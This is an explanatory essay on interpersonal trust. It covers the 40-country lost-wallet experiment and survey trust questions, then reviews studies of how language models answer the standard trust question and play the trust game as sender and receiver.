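For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant took each wallet to the front desk of a bank, theatre, museum, post office, hotel, police station or other public office, said it had been lying in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left. Each wallet was a transparent card case with a key, a grocery list in the local language and three business cards giving a fictitious owner's name and email address. Some also held local money worth $13.45, adjusted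 for purchasing power. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. Money raised the reporting rate in 38 of the 40 countries and did not significantly lower it in the other two. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with $94.15. Reporting there rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one.

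Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain this, because security cameras, onlookers and differences in American state laws on lost property didn't meaningfully change the effect of money. Employees also didn't report the wallets and keep the cash. When the researchers collected a subset of the wallets, they got back more than 98% of the money. Concern for the owner explains part of the behaviour, since employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key, which is valuable only to the owner. People may also dislike seeing themselves as thieves. In surveys in the same three countries, respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held.

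Reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, and differences in national income did not explain most of that variation. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, Switzerland and Norway had the highest rates, China and Morocco had the lowest, and the United States was in the middle.

China's position is striking because its people are as likely as Swedes to say that most people can be trusted. A narrow radius of trust would help explain the contrast. But the wallet measure has its own weakness. Employees who kept the wallet safely at the desk for the owner to collect but never sent an email were counted as not having reported it. The researchers' checks suggest that national differences in email use didn't distort the results, but customs for handling lost property could still differ.

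### What the trust question has to do with wallets

Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?*, compared the wallet results with eight survey measures. The standard trust question did well. Its correlation with reporting rates across countries was 0.58, which corresponds to about a third of the variation between countries. In the 30 countries where the researchers could correct for measurement error, the correction raised the correlation from 0.58 to 0.69, or about half of the variation. When trust was one standard deviation higher, the reporting rate was 9.5 percentage points higher on average. The best predictor, a question about how likely a stranger would be to return a lost item, did only slightly better, at 10.65 points.

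Answers to the Global Preferences Survey question about whether others have only the best intentions had no statistically detectable relationship with how often people returned the wallets. The survey's designers had chosen this question because it predicted how much people sent to strangers in trust games. The other question also appears to measure trust in people generally, but it does track how honestly a country's people behave.

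This result fits Glaeser's finding better than it fits the 2012 comparison of countries. The wallet study deserves more weight here because it used one procedure throughout, although returning a wallet isn't the same as repaying someone who has chosen to trust you. Another limitation is that it compared front-desk employees in larger cities with surveys of whole populations. But when Tannenbaum and colleagues restricted the survey data to employed people in cities of at least 100,000, the trust question remained one of the two strongest predictors among the items they could test this way.

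People may know roughly how honest their compatriots are and answer the trust question accordingly, which would count against Uslaner's view that the answer has little to do with experience. But the correlation could also arise because trusting people tend to be trustworthy themselves, as Glaeser found. If so, a country with many of them will return more wallets even if nobody there can predict well how others behave. The question about lost items asks directly for a forecast, and its success in predicting returns suggests that people know something about how their own country compares with others.

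### How well people predict honesty

People can correctly judge which countries are more honest and still misjudge how honest strangers are. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict reporting rates in the United States. The members of the public knew that the most accurate of them would earn a bonus. The table compares the average predictions with the results from the three countries where the researchers tested all three amounts.

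| Money in the wallet | Actual rate, US, UK and Poland combined (%) | Public's prediction for the US (%) | Economists' prediction for the US (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 73 | 69 |
| $13.45 | 61 | 65 | 69 |
| $94.15 | 72 | 55 | 66 |

The public expected honesty to fall as the money in the wallets increased, but it rose. Only 18% predicted a rise, compared with 29% of the economists. The public misjudged how temptation works and was not simply pessimistic about people. They appear to have been far too optimistic about empty wallets and too pessimistic about full ones, although the comparison is inexact because the actual rates include Britain and Poland.

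Other evidence suggests more consistently that people are too pessimistic about strangers' honesty. The World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* (2025) compares the 40-country experiment with answers from 2019 to the question about strangers returning lost items. Expected and actual return rates correlated at 0.62 across countries, but the actual rate was 1.8 times the expected rate. In Toronto, survey respondents expected 23% of lost wallets to be returned, but more than 80% were returned in an experiment. In another experiment, people returned two thirds of 200 wallets dropped in 20 North American cities, about double the rate American respondents expected.

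The size of this gap is less certain than its direction. Respondents to the 2019 question chose between "not at all likely", "somewhat likely" and "very likely", so converting their answers into an expected percentage requires assigning a number to each phrase. The 40-country experiment also tested employees at a desk, whose jobs may make them more careful with lost property than a passer-by. That objection doesn't apply to the wallets dropped in North American cities, because the people who returned them had chosen to pick them up. Those finders may not be typical of everyone who walked past, but they are the people a wallet's owner depends on to return it.

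## How models answer the survey question on trust

Researchers have mostly asked language models the standard trust question as one of ten questions. Together, the answers place a model among countries on a map. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) established this method in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, and later researchers have kept it. The version they published in 2024 covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to the GPT-4o of May 2024, all of which OpenAI has since replaced.

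### From ten answers to a place on the map

The cultural map, a chart by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, arranges countries by how their people answer ten questions in the Integrated Values Surveys. One is the standard trust question. The others concern happiness, respect for authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, goals for the country and the qualities children should learn.

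Tao and colleagues opened each prompt with the sentence "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." Nine other versions replaced "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person", "individual" or "world citizen". The survey question and instructions for answering it came next. For trust, the model had to choose option A, the trusting answer, or option B, the careful one, and give no reasons. They set the temperature to 0, which removes almost all randomness from the answers, so they ran each prompt only once.

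Tao and colleagues used principal component analysis to turn ten answers into two coordinates. This technique finds weighted sums of the answers that capture as much as possible of the variation among human respondents. The first sum separates "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, from "self-expression" values, such as tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The second separates traditional from secular values. They applied the weights from the human data to each model's answers, averaged the results over the ten wordings, and measured the straight-line distance from the model's point to the points of 107 countries and territories.

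GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and Andorra (0.21), and farthest from Jordan (4.10). GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden and GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands, and both were farthest from Jordan. Tao and colleagues concluded that all five models express values like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They gave one of OpenAI's GPT models most of the World Values Survey, kept 262 items, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then calculated how closely the model's average answers followed those of each of 65 nations across all the items. The model's answers were most similar to those of the United States and Uruguay. Among the 49 nations with a score for cultural distance from the United States, more distant nations tended to resemble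 the model less, with a correlation of −0.70.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index of cultural distance itself comes from World Values Survey answers. Any model that answers the survey rather like Americans will resemble a country less the farther that country is from the United States. Resemblance also rose with national income and human development, and both correlations were stronger, at 0.85, so the model may have resembled rich societies in general more than American society in particular. Rich societies differ widely in trust, as the gap between France and Denmark shows.

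### What a map position reveals about trust

Finns are unusually trusting, but GPT-4o's position near them on the map doesn't show that its answers express as much trust in strangers. The map's two axes capture only 39% of the variation in human answers, and trust is one of the ten questions used. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis on evaluating AI models, gives the trust question a loading of 0.44 on the axis from survival to self-expression. A loading works like a correlation, so the trust answer shares only about a fifth of its variation with that axis. Tao and colleagues come close to inferring trust from map position when they warn that people who write with GPT's help may convey more interpersonal trust than they intend, because its answers lean towards self-expression.

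A model's other answers can also offset a distrustful one. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) uses a simpler version of the map, in which a population's position between survival and self-expression is the plain average of five answers, each expressed in standard deviations from the human mean. On the trust question, saying that you need to be careful is 0.63 standard deviations below the mean. On the question of how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 to 10, an answer of 10 is 2.0 standard deviations above it. A model that gave both answers and matched the human average on the other three would be 0.27 units from the centre, towards self-expression. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre, so this distance is substantial, and the model would look fairly Western despite giving the least trusting answer available.

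The example is realistic. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the ten questions with GPT-4o in May 2026, and it rated homosexuality 10 every time. That answer pushes GPT-4o strongly towards Finland and the Netherlands, however it answers the question on trust.

A model whose answers generally resemble those of Western countries can still differ from them on a single question. Johnson tested PaLM, a Google model from 2022, on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours. Its answers were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and farthest from those of the Netherlands. The level of trust a model reflects can therefore be judged only from its answers to the trust question.

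Atari and colleagues analysed the survey's trust questions separately and found a pattern similar to the overall one. However, the model was particularly close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes, but not on trust. A distance measure that combines several trust questions also does not show whether the model is more or less trusting than people in a given country.

### The trouble with a single forced answer

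A model's answer to the trust question is hard to compare with a country's level of trust. A model that must choose A or B, at a setting that always yields its most probable answer, will score either 0% or 100%. Albania's 3% is close to the lower extreme, but no country is near the upper one. Asking the question in ten wordings allows scores in between, but a score of 70% means only that three of the wordings led the model to give the wary answer, not that the model represents a population in which 30% of people are wary.

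The prompt adds to the problem by asking the model to answer as an average human being. Only about 28% of respondents in the World Values Survey data that Daryani and colleagues use say that most people can be trusted. A model that plays this role accurately should therefore choose option B, which advises care, every time. It would then get the same score as a society in which nobody trusts anyone, because it had described people correctly. A model that chose option A might have inaccurate information about people, or it might have ignored the role and given the polite answer its developers had rewarded.

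The prompt asks the model to portray someone rather than give its own view of strangers, and the ten descriptors don't all describe the same person. "Typical person" and "average individual" are near-synonyms, but "world citizen" suggests somebody cosmopolitan, who may well be more trusting than most. Tao and colleagues found that particular wordings didn't systematically affect map position. But map position combines the trust answer with nine others, so it could hide a change in the trust answer.

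### How steady the trust answer is

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested five leading models of the time on questions of this kind. According to Nguyen and Ahmad's summary, the tests failed on stability, extrapolability and steerability. Stability means that a result survives changes in the test that shouldn't matter. Extrapolability means that resembling a culture on some issues predicts resembling it on others, which an inference from Finland's place on the map to Finland's level of trust requires. Steerability means that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a chosen culture.

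Nguyen and Ahmad set out to measure the instability question by question, using twelve models. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in May 2026 and nine small open models in July. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first, σ_seed, is the spread of ten answers to an identical prompt. The second, σ_prompt, is the spread over 30 prompts, which combine the ten descriptors of Tao and colleagues with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The denominator, σ_culture, is the spread of the twelve models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means a model's own answers vary more than those averages do, so a single test can't reliably distinguish that model from the rest.

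On the trust question, σ_culture is 0.44. For Phi3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, σ_seed is 0.48 and σ_prompt is 0.45, and their sum is about 2.1 times σ_culture. Because the question has only two answers, one can calculate the split of answers from each standard deviation. A value of 0.48 over ten runs means that seven answers went one way and three the other.

| Model | Split over ten identical prompts | Split over 30 wordings | Ratio |
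|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10–0 | 30–0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10–0 | 30–0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10–0 | 30–0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10–0 | 30–0 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 10–0 | 29–1 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 10–0 | 24–6 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10–0 | 23–7 | 0.99 |
| Yi-6B | 7–3 | 30–0 | 1.11 |
| AceGPT-7B | 9–1 | 20–2 | 1.40 |
| Gemma2-2B | 7–3 | 26–4 | 1.90 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 7–3 | 26–4 | 1.90 |
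| Phi3-Mini | 7–3 | 22–8 | 2.14 |

The median ratio for the trust question is 0.96. The ratio exceeds 1 for five of the twelve models, about the same share as across all the questions (42%). Trust is near the middle of the questions by this measure, with a median between those for abortion (1.38) and respect for authority (0.42).

The twelve models can't all have leaned the same way, because their averages would then have been too close together to produce a standard deviation (σ_culture) of 0.44. At least three models must have mostly chosen trust and at least three must have mostly chosen care, though the standard deviation doesn't show which answer was more common. So language models in general don't express a single level of trust when they answer this question, even though every model whose answers were complete enough to plot fell on the self-expression side of the map, including models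 made in China.

GPT-4o's row shows how little we can learn by taking the replies literally. GPT-4o gave the same answer in 24 of its 30 replies, but we don't know which answer, so the share of trusting replies is either 80% or 20%. The first figure would make GPT-4o more trusting than Denmark, and the second would put it close to India. A map position near Finland is compatible with either figure.

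A temperature of 0 can hide variation in a model's answers. At that setting Yi-6B, a Chinese model, gave the same answer to all 30 wordings, so the standard method would have classed it as unanimous. When Nguyen and Ahmad raised the temperature to 1 and repeated one prompt ten times, three of the ten answers changed. The Qwen2.5 models stayed unanimous under the same treatment, which is stronger evidence that they have a settled answer. Nguyen and Ahmad ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deterministic settings, so its answers to identical prompts could not vary. Its consistency over the 30 wordings is still some evidence of a settled answer, particularly since its rating of homosexuality changed in 25 of 29 rewordings.

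The ratio has weaknesses. Its denominator compares models with one another, not with countries, so adding a few models with unusual answers to the panel would make all the others look more reliable. Adding the two kinds of noise together also gives the highest plausible total. If they are instead combined as independent errors, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, AceGPT-7B drops just below 1 and four models remain above it.

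It is also debatable whether all this variation is noise. Atari and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question to get a spread comparable to the spread of opinion in a country. On their approach, a model whose answers split seven to three comes closer to representing a society than one that always gives the same answer, while on Nguyen and Ahmad's approach the second model is more reliable. Both approaches are defensible because they suit different aims. Consistency is desirable if the aim is to learn what the model itself tends to say, but it is a defect if the aim is to reproduce a population, since no population is unanimous.

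A steady answer does not have to come from any culture. Nguyen and Ahmad stress that their ratio tests reliability (whether repeated measurements agree), not validity (whether they measure the intended thing). All 30 prompts presented the trusting answer first and labelled it A, so a model with a habit of choosing the first option, or the last, would have given 30 identical answers regardless of what the options said about trust. Reversing the options or rephrasing the question would test this. Johnson found that LaMDA, a Google model she tested in May 2022, gave divergent answers about family depending on whether it was asked how important or how unimportant family was.

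### Refusals and hedged answers

Models sometimes refuse survey questions, but they have seldom refused the one on trust. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, only GPT-3.5-turbo refused any questions, and only those on homosexuality and abortion. Llama3.1-8B refused the same two questions in all 30 of Nguyen and Ahmad's wordings. The exception on trust was AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic speakers. It gave no usable answer to eight of the 30 wordings, so the 20–2 split in its row excludes those eight.

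Models rarely refuse to answer partly because researchers firmly insist on an answer. A model told to pick A or B without giving reasons can't reply that it depends, which many people would consider the most sensible response to a question about "most people". Human respondents can at least say they don't know. The noncommittal replies in Mahajan and colleagues' tests suggest that a forced answer may hide a model's tendency to avoid generalizing.

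Hedging can also be counted as instability. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that GPT-4o scored worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini over the ten questions because larger models qualify or rephrase their answers more, and the software that parses the replies records a difference even when the answer is the same. They have no direct evidence for this. On the trust question, however, the two models' ratios are almost the same.

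The framing of the request affects how many answers are usable. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) used the European Social Survey, which has three social trust questions about how trustworthy, fair and helpful most people are. The study gave Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B the background of real respondents and asked for a single number on the survey's scale. Across the study's 42 questions, about 98% of the planned comparisons had a valid human answer and a readable model answer. The exception was Llama with prompts that described the respondent in the third person, where coverage fell to 76%. If the missing answers differ from the rest, an average of the remaining ones will be misleading.

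### Asking for percentages

One way to avoid the forced choice is to read the probabilities a model assigns to the two answers. Johnson's benchmark does this for several paraphrases of each survey question, averages the results and corrects for the model's general preference for certain answer words. Many commercial developers don't provide these probabilities, however. The probabilities also tend to be much more lopsided than human opinion, with nearly all the weight on one or two answers, according to earlier studies cited in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025).

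Liu and colleagues instead asked models to write out percentages for every answer, a method that an earlier comparison had found more accurate than either reading probabilities or drawing repeated samples. They tested models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 144 questions from the World Values Survey and scored each model's percentages against each country's. For a question with two answers, the score is 1 minus the gap between the two shares. Applying it to the trust question shows how much a forced choice distorts the comparison:

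| Share of trusting answers from a model | Score against Denmark (74%) | Score against United States (37%) | Score against Colombia (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (always trusts) | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 0% (always careful) | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

A model that always answered "you need to be very careful" would match Colombia almost perfectly, even with no information about Colombians. It would also score fairly well in nearly every other country, because most people in most countries give that answer.

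DeepSeek-R1's average score over all the questions was 0.897 against the United States and 0.786 against Egypt. GPT-5 had the highest average over all countries, at 0.862. These averages are as uninformative about trust as the map is, because an error of 50 percentage points on one two-answer question would lower an average over 144 questions by only 0.0035.

In a study published in September 2026, Daryani and colleagues tested the trust question itself on much newer models. They gave GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash the standard question with a description of a population, and asked each model to estimate what share of that population would choose each answer. They repeated every request ten times and averaged the replies. With trust coded as 1 and care as 2, the models' mean was 1.70 and the survey's was 1.72. This means the models estimated that about 30% of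 people would say that most people can be trusted, compared with about 28% in the survey.

The models' mean estimate of trust was off by only about 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for homosexuality and 0.32 for abortion, more contentious subjects on which the models overestimated how permissive people are. The comparison is rough, because the survey mean pools individual respondents while the models' mean pools estimates for populations of very different sizes. Still, three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression, and overestimating trust seems to have contributed almost nothing to that error.

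However, the 30% combines results from the four models and probably comes mostly from prompts that named a country, so it isn't a default answer. The models may also have learned the figures from published World Values Survey tables, which are easy to find online.

Daryani and colleagues also asked about "a population of adults" without naming a country. They combined the estimates for all the questions except national pride, which makes no sense without a nation, and looked for the countries that each model described most similarly to this unnamed population. Uruguay and Argentina were among the five closest for every model, and the United States was among them for every model except Claude. The study's 40 countries include no Nordic ones, so Finland couldn't have come first. But they do include Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and none of these was among any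 model's closest five. Tao and colleagues may have found a resemblance to Protestant Europe because they asked about one "average human being" and forced a choice, but the two studies also used different models, which could explain the difference.

The unnamed population wasn't typical either. Depending on the model, its position was on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from where surveys place the 40 countries. The centre of the map is only 0.40 units from them on average, so a model whose answers reflected something like the world as a whole would have come closer.

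Estimating how people answer the trust question is also different from estimating how trustworthy people are. A model could correctly expect both that 30% of respondents will call most people trustworthy and that most strangers will hand in a lost wallet, because people badly underestimate how often lost wallets are returned.

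## How models play the trust game

Researchers have had models play the trust game as sender and as receiver, and have asked them to predict how much money people will return. Many studies call all three "trust", but only the predictions directly show what a model expects of strangers.

### What models send

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, several GPT-3.5 models and two families of open models play the sender with $10. Each model played 53 invented characters with a name, age, job and address, so the results don't show how the models play by default. GPT-4's characters sent $6.90 on average, while people in an earlier experiment sent about $6. Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's trust behaviour closely resembles that of humans. Developers have long since replaced all the models tested.

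Their control experiment weakens that conclusion. In a version of the game where the receiver couldn't return anything, GPT-4's characters sent $6.30, while people sent $3.60. Cox's method subtracts these amounts from what was sent in the regular game. By that measure, the chance of a return accounted for about $2.40 of what people sent (40%) and $0.60 of what GPT-4's characters sent (9%). GPT-4's average was close to the human one mainly because its characters were generous.

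Models also sent more when given characters. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, tested chatbots without characters by typing the rules into the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now called Gemini) between November 2023 and January 2024. Senders had 12 points and could pass 0, 4, 8 or 12. Each chatbot played 600 to 700 games and passed about half its points on average. ChatGPT-4 had passed a median of 70% when playing Xie's characters.

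The human comparison group, 82 women from an experiment on testosterone, also passed about half of what they were given, but their choices had twice the standard deviation of any chatbot's. The models matched the average human sender but didn't reproduce the mix of cautious and trusting people.

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (July 2025), Buyl, Fettach and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 on 12 investment questions, each asked with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. A model's score was the share of the budget it handed over. On questions with only two options, choosing to cooperate scored 100%. With no prior conversation, GPT-4o averaged 79% at the $10 budget, DeepSeek 75% and Gemini 58%. At $100,000, GPT-4o fell to 71% and Gemini to 33%, while DeepSeek stayed at 75%.

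These scores are weak evidence of how much the models would send in a standard trust game, because only two of the 12 questions closely resemble one. The others include a request for a gift, a prisoner's dilemma and loans at 10% interest. Buyl and colleagues also had no human players to compare the models with. Their attempts to build trust through friendly conversation or instructions were more informative. The approaches that most improved a model's answers to a trust questionnaire were not the ones that most increased its investments, and in some comparisons the two measures moved in opposite directions. Stated trust is therefore a poor guide to what models do with money, as it is for people.

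*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 much newer models from seven developers on 38 games, without assigning them a character or a goal. Three of the games concern trust: the standard trust game, a ten-round version, and a game in which an employer sets a wage and a worker then chooses how hard to work. Affonso combined the results of these three games into an index from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest (0.66) and GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, scored lowest (0.03). The table shows each developer's average on the index and how often its models cooperated in ten other games, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

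| Developer (number of models) | Trust index | Cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (1) | 0.59 | 20 |
| Anthropic (6) | 0.57 | 55 |
| Mistral (1) | 0.50 | 38 |
| Alibaba (1) | 0.45 | 49 |
| Google (6) | 0.44 | 32 |
| DeepSeek (2) | 0.41 | 34 |
| OpenAI (8) | 0.40 | 28 |

Trust differs only modestly between developers, although Affonso emphasizes the differences between them. GPT-5 Nano alone lowers OpenAI's average considerably. The other seven OpenAI models average about 0.45, roughly the same as Google's models. Cooperation is also a poor measure of trust, since Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has one of the lowest cooperation rates in the study but a fairly high trust index.

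The index covers three games, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a model sends half its money. The nine most capable models played each game only once against each opponent, and the opponents were simple programs, so the models' individual scores are imprecise. Even so, a range from 0.03 to 0.66 is too wide to say that language models show a single level of trust as senders.

### What models return

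The chatbots in Ou and colleagues' one-shot game were more generous receivers than people. The women returned 17% of the points they held, Claude 23%, Bard about 27% and ChatGPT-4 32%. These percentages include the 12 points each receiver started with and could also give away, so they aren't return ratios. If a sender passes 8 points, the receiver holds 36 and must return 8 of them, or 22%, for the sender to break even. A receiver who returned 17% would give back about 6 points, leaving the sender with a loss, while one who returned 32% would give back between 11 and 12.

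In the first round of a six-round game with the same partner, people returned 34%, twice as much as in the one-shot game, presumably because they wanted the partner to keep sending. ChatGPT-4 also returned more than in the one-shot game, at 51%. Claude and Bard returned less, between 17% and 21%.

The models also adjusted little to their partners' behavior. When a receiver returned a share 10 percentage points higher, human senders passed about 14 points more of their endowment in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard barely changed the amount they passed, and Claude passed about 2 points less.

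The procedure may partly explain this. Each chatbot played against itself and wrote out many games in one reply, so it never had to discover how an independent partner would behave. A model writing both parts may also tend to produce a tidy story in which one player's kindness is met with kindness from the other. In Johnson and Mislin's pooled data, people who play both roles return less than those who play only one, which is the opposite of the effect suggested here for models.

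### Why some reasoning models send nothing

In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) report what they call a collapse of trust in two OpenAI models, o1-mini and o3-mini. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played the sender for ten rounds, with a new $10 each round. The receiver was a program that returned a fixed share of the tripled money, either nothing, half or all of it. The prompt stated that the receiver would stay the same, and gave the number of rounds remaining and the average amount each side had sent so far. It also described the model as a "helpful", "profit-maximizing" or "risk-seeking" assistant.

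Li and colleagues report each model's earnings as a fraction of the highest possible sum, which makes it possible to calculate roughly how much the model sent. A model that sends X dollars over ten rounds finishes with 100 − X if the receiver returns nothing, 100 + 0.5X if the receiver returns half and 100 + 2X if the receiver returns everything. When DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was maximizing profit against the receiver who returned half, it earned 90% of the possible $150, or $135, so it must have sent about $70. The other figures in the table were calculated the same way and are accurate to within about $2.

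| Model and instruction | Sent if receiver returns nothing ($) | Sent if receiver returns half ($) | Sent if receiver returns all ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, profit-maximizing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini, profit-maximizing | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1, profit-maximizing | 7 | 70 | 63 |
| o1-mini, helpful | 4 | 67 | 69 |
| o3-mini, helpful | 8 | 94 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-R1, helpful | 8 | 91 | 85 |
| o1-mini, risk-seeking | 87 | 94 | 96 |
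| o3-mini, risk-seeking | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1, risk-seeking | 43 | 97 | 97 |

With the same partner and the same rules, o3-mini sent nothing, almost everything or everything depending on a single word in the prompt. A general distrust of strangers doesn't explain this well, because a model's opinion of strangers has no obvious reason to change when its own goal does. The helpful version tested its partner and adjusted, sending only $8 in total to the receiver who returned nothing, so generosity doesn't explain its transfers either. The risk-seeking version sent all $100 to that same receiver, which is hard to call trust.

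The models' explanations suggest a game-theoretic calculation instead. One explanation is that "the receiver's dominant strategy is to return nothing", so any transfer would be a loss. This is the standard theoretical argument for selfish players, and it also applies to a ten-round game. A selfish receiver keeps everything in the last round, so the sender sends nothing then. The receiver therefore gains nothing by being generous in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

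Such a calculation can be valid and still lead to low earnings. Because the profit-maximizing models sent nothing, they got no evidence that the receiver would have returned money. In later rounds, they cited the absence of returns as a reason to keep sending nothing. They finished with about $100, when they could have had $150 with one receiver and $300 with another. Some explanations describe the exchange as a one-shot game, although the prompt announced ten rounds with the same receiver. Li and colleagues interpret this as a failure to think ahead, and the forgone earnings support that interpretation.

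*The AI in the Mirror* (2025), a study of models in a game of shared contributions, warns that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of why it acted. However, other models' behaviour is also consistent with calculation rather than trust. In Affonso's ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47% to under 2%. Their partners' trustworthiness had not changed between the two rounds. Not every model plays this way, as Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

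The backward argument depends on knowing which round is last, so *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) tests models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma that ends at random. Li and colleagues similarly did not tell o1-mini how many rounds were left, and its transfers hardly changed. This result counts against the backward argument as the cause, but it fits the explanations that treated the exchange as a one-shot game.

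Reasoning models cooperate when the payoffs clearly favour it. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) used a "harmony game", in which cooperating pays more whatever the other player does. The reasoning models cooperated in every round, even with hostile partners. Non-reasoning models often failed to cooperate. They also reacted to the partner's reputation and displayed emotions, although neither affected which choice paid more.

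DeepSeek-R1's transcripts also suggest that it recognized the game. Li and colleagues made this easy by closely following the instructions that Berg and colleagues gave their human players. In one transcript, the model worked out that sending pays if the receiver returns more than a third, recalled that "behavioral data suggests that returns often exceed 1/3", and sent the full $10. In another, it went through the theoretical argument for sending nothing. Any textbook account of the trust game includes both ideas, but they lead to opposite choices, so recognition alone can't explain why a model sends little. If a model recognizes the game, however, the amount it sends may depend on which part of the literature it recalls, and hardly at all on how it would treat a stranger who asked for help. Testing this would require a disguised version of the game, such as a decision about lending tools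 to a new neighbour.

The distrust interpretation still holds in a narrower sense, because assuming that the receiver is selfish is a pessimistic forecast, even if it concerns an idealized player. To know whether the model makes the same forecast about real people, researchers would need to ask it separately. Li and colleagues recorded transfers and explanations but no such forecasts. Kumar and colleagues did ask, and their results with a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, show that forecasts and transfers can differ widely. Their two retrained copies of OLMo expected to get back $12.60 and $13.20 if they sent an unfamiliar person $10. Although both expected a profit, they sent only $3.40 and $1.10. Judged by their transfers alone, both copies would have seemed distrustful.

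Reasoning alone doesn't seem to make models keep their money. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model and sent a lot. Affonso tested two models with extended reasoning on and off, and their cooperation rates barely changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% and 40% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 27% and 29%. An instruction to maximize profit doesn't explain every case either, since GPT-5 Nano had a trust index of 0.03 without one. The best-supported explanation for the collapse in o1-mini and o3-mini is that the instruction triggered calculation, which caused the collapse. The transfers alone don't show whether these models also expect little of people.

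### What models expect people to return

In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu set out to measure a model's prior expectations about receivers, before it is given any evidence, as a full distribution rather than a single number. Their method works like the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line. After enough repetitions, little of the original message remains, and the result reflects the assumptions of those who passed it on.

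The quantity of interest is the return ratio, r. Yan and colleagues describe beliefs about r with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. One can think of them as a memory of α dollars that receivers returned and β dollars that they kept, so the expected return ratio is α/(α + β). The larger the two numbers are, the more firmly the belief resists new evidence. The model of behaviour is Binomial, meaning that every dollar of the tripled money comes back with probability r, independently of the others. Under these assumptions, someone who sees receivers return s dollars out of n updates their belief by simple addition:

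new expected ratio = (α + s) / (α + β + n)

Yan and colleagues use human data from Johnson and Mislin's pooled experiments, in which the return ratio has a mean of 0.372 and a standard deviation of 0.114. A Beta distribution with α = 6.3 and β = 10.7 has the same mean and spread. Suppose someone with this prior sees five past games in which the senders passed $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. The $25 they sent became $75, and the receivers returned $38, just over half. The new expected ratio is (6.3 + 38) / (17 + 75), which is 0.48. This is most of the way from 0.37 to the observed ratio of 0.51, because the calculation gives the observations a weight of 75 and the prior a weight of 17.

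A computer then uses the answer to generate returns for five new pairs. With r set to 0.48, they hand back about $36 of the $75 on average. The model receives only these new pairs. For the person in the example, the expected ratio would then fall to about 0.46, and after another round to about 0.44. Each round closes a little under a fifth of the remaining gap to the prior mean. After 30 rounds, the starting point has almost no influence, and the answers hover around 0.37.

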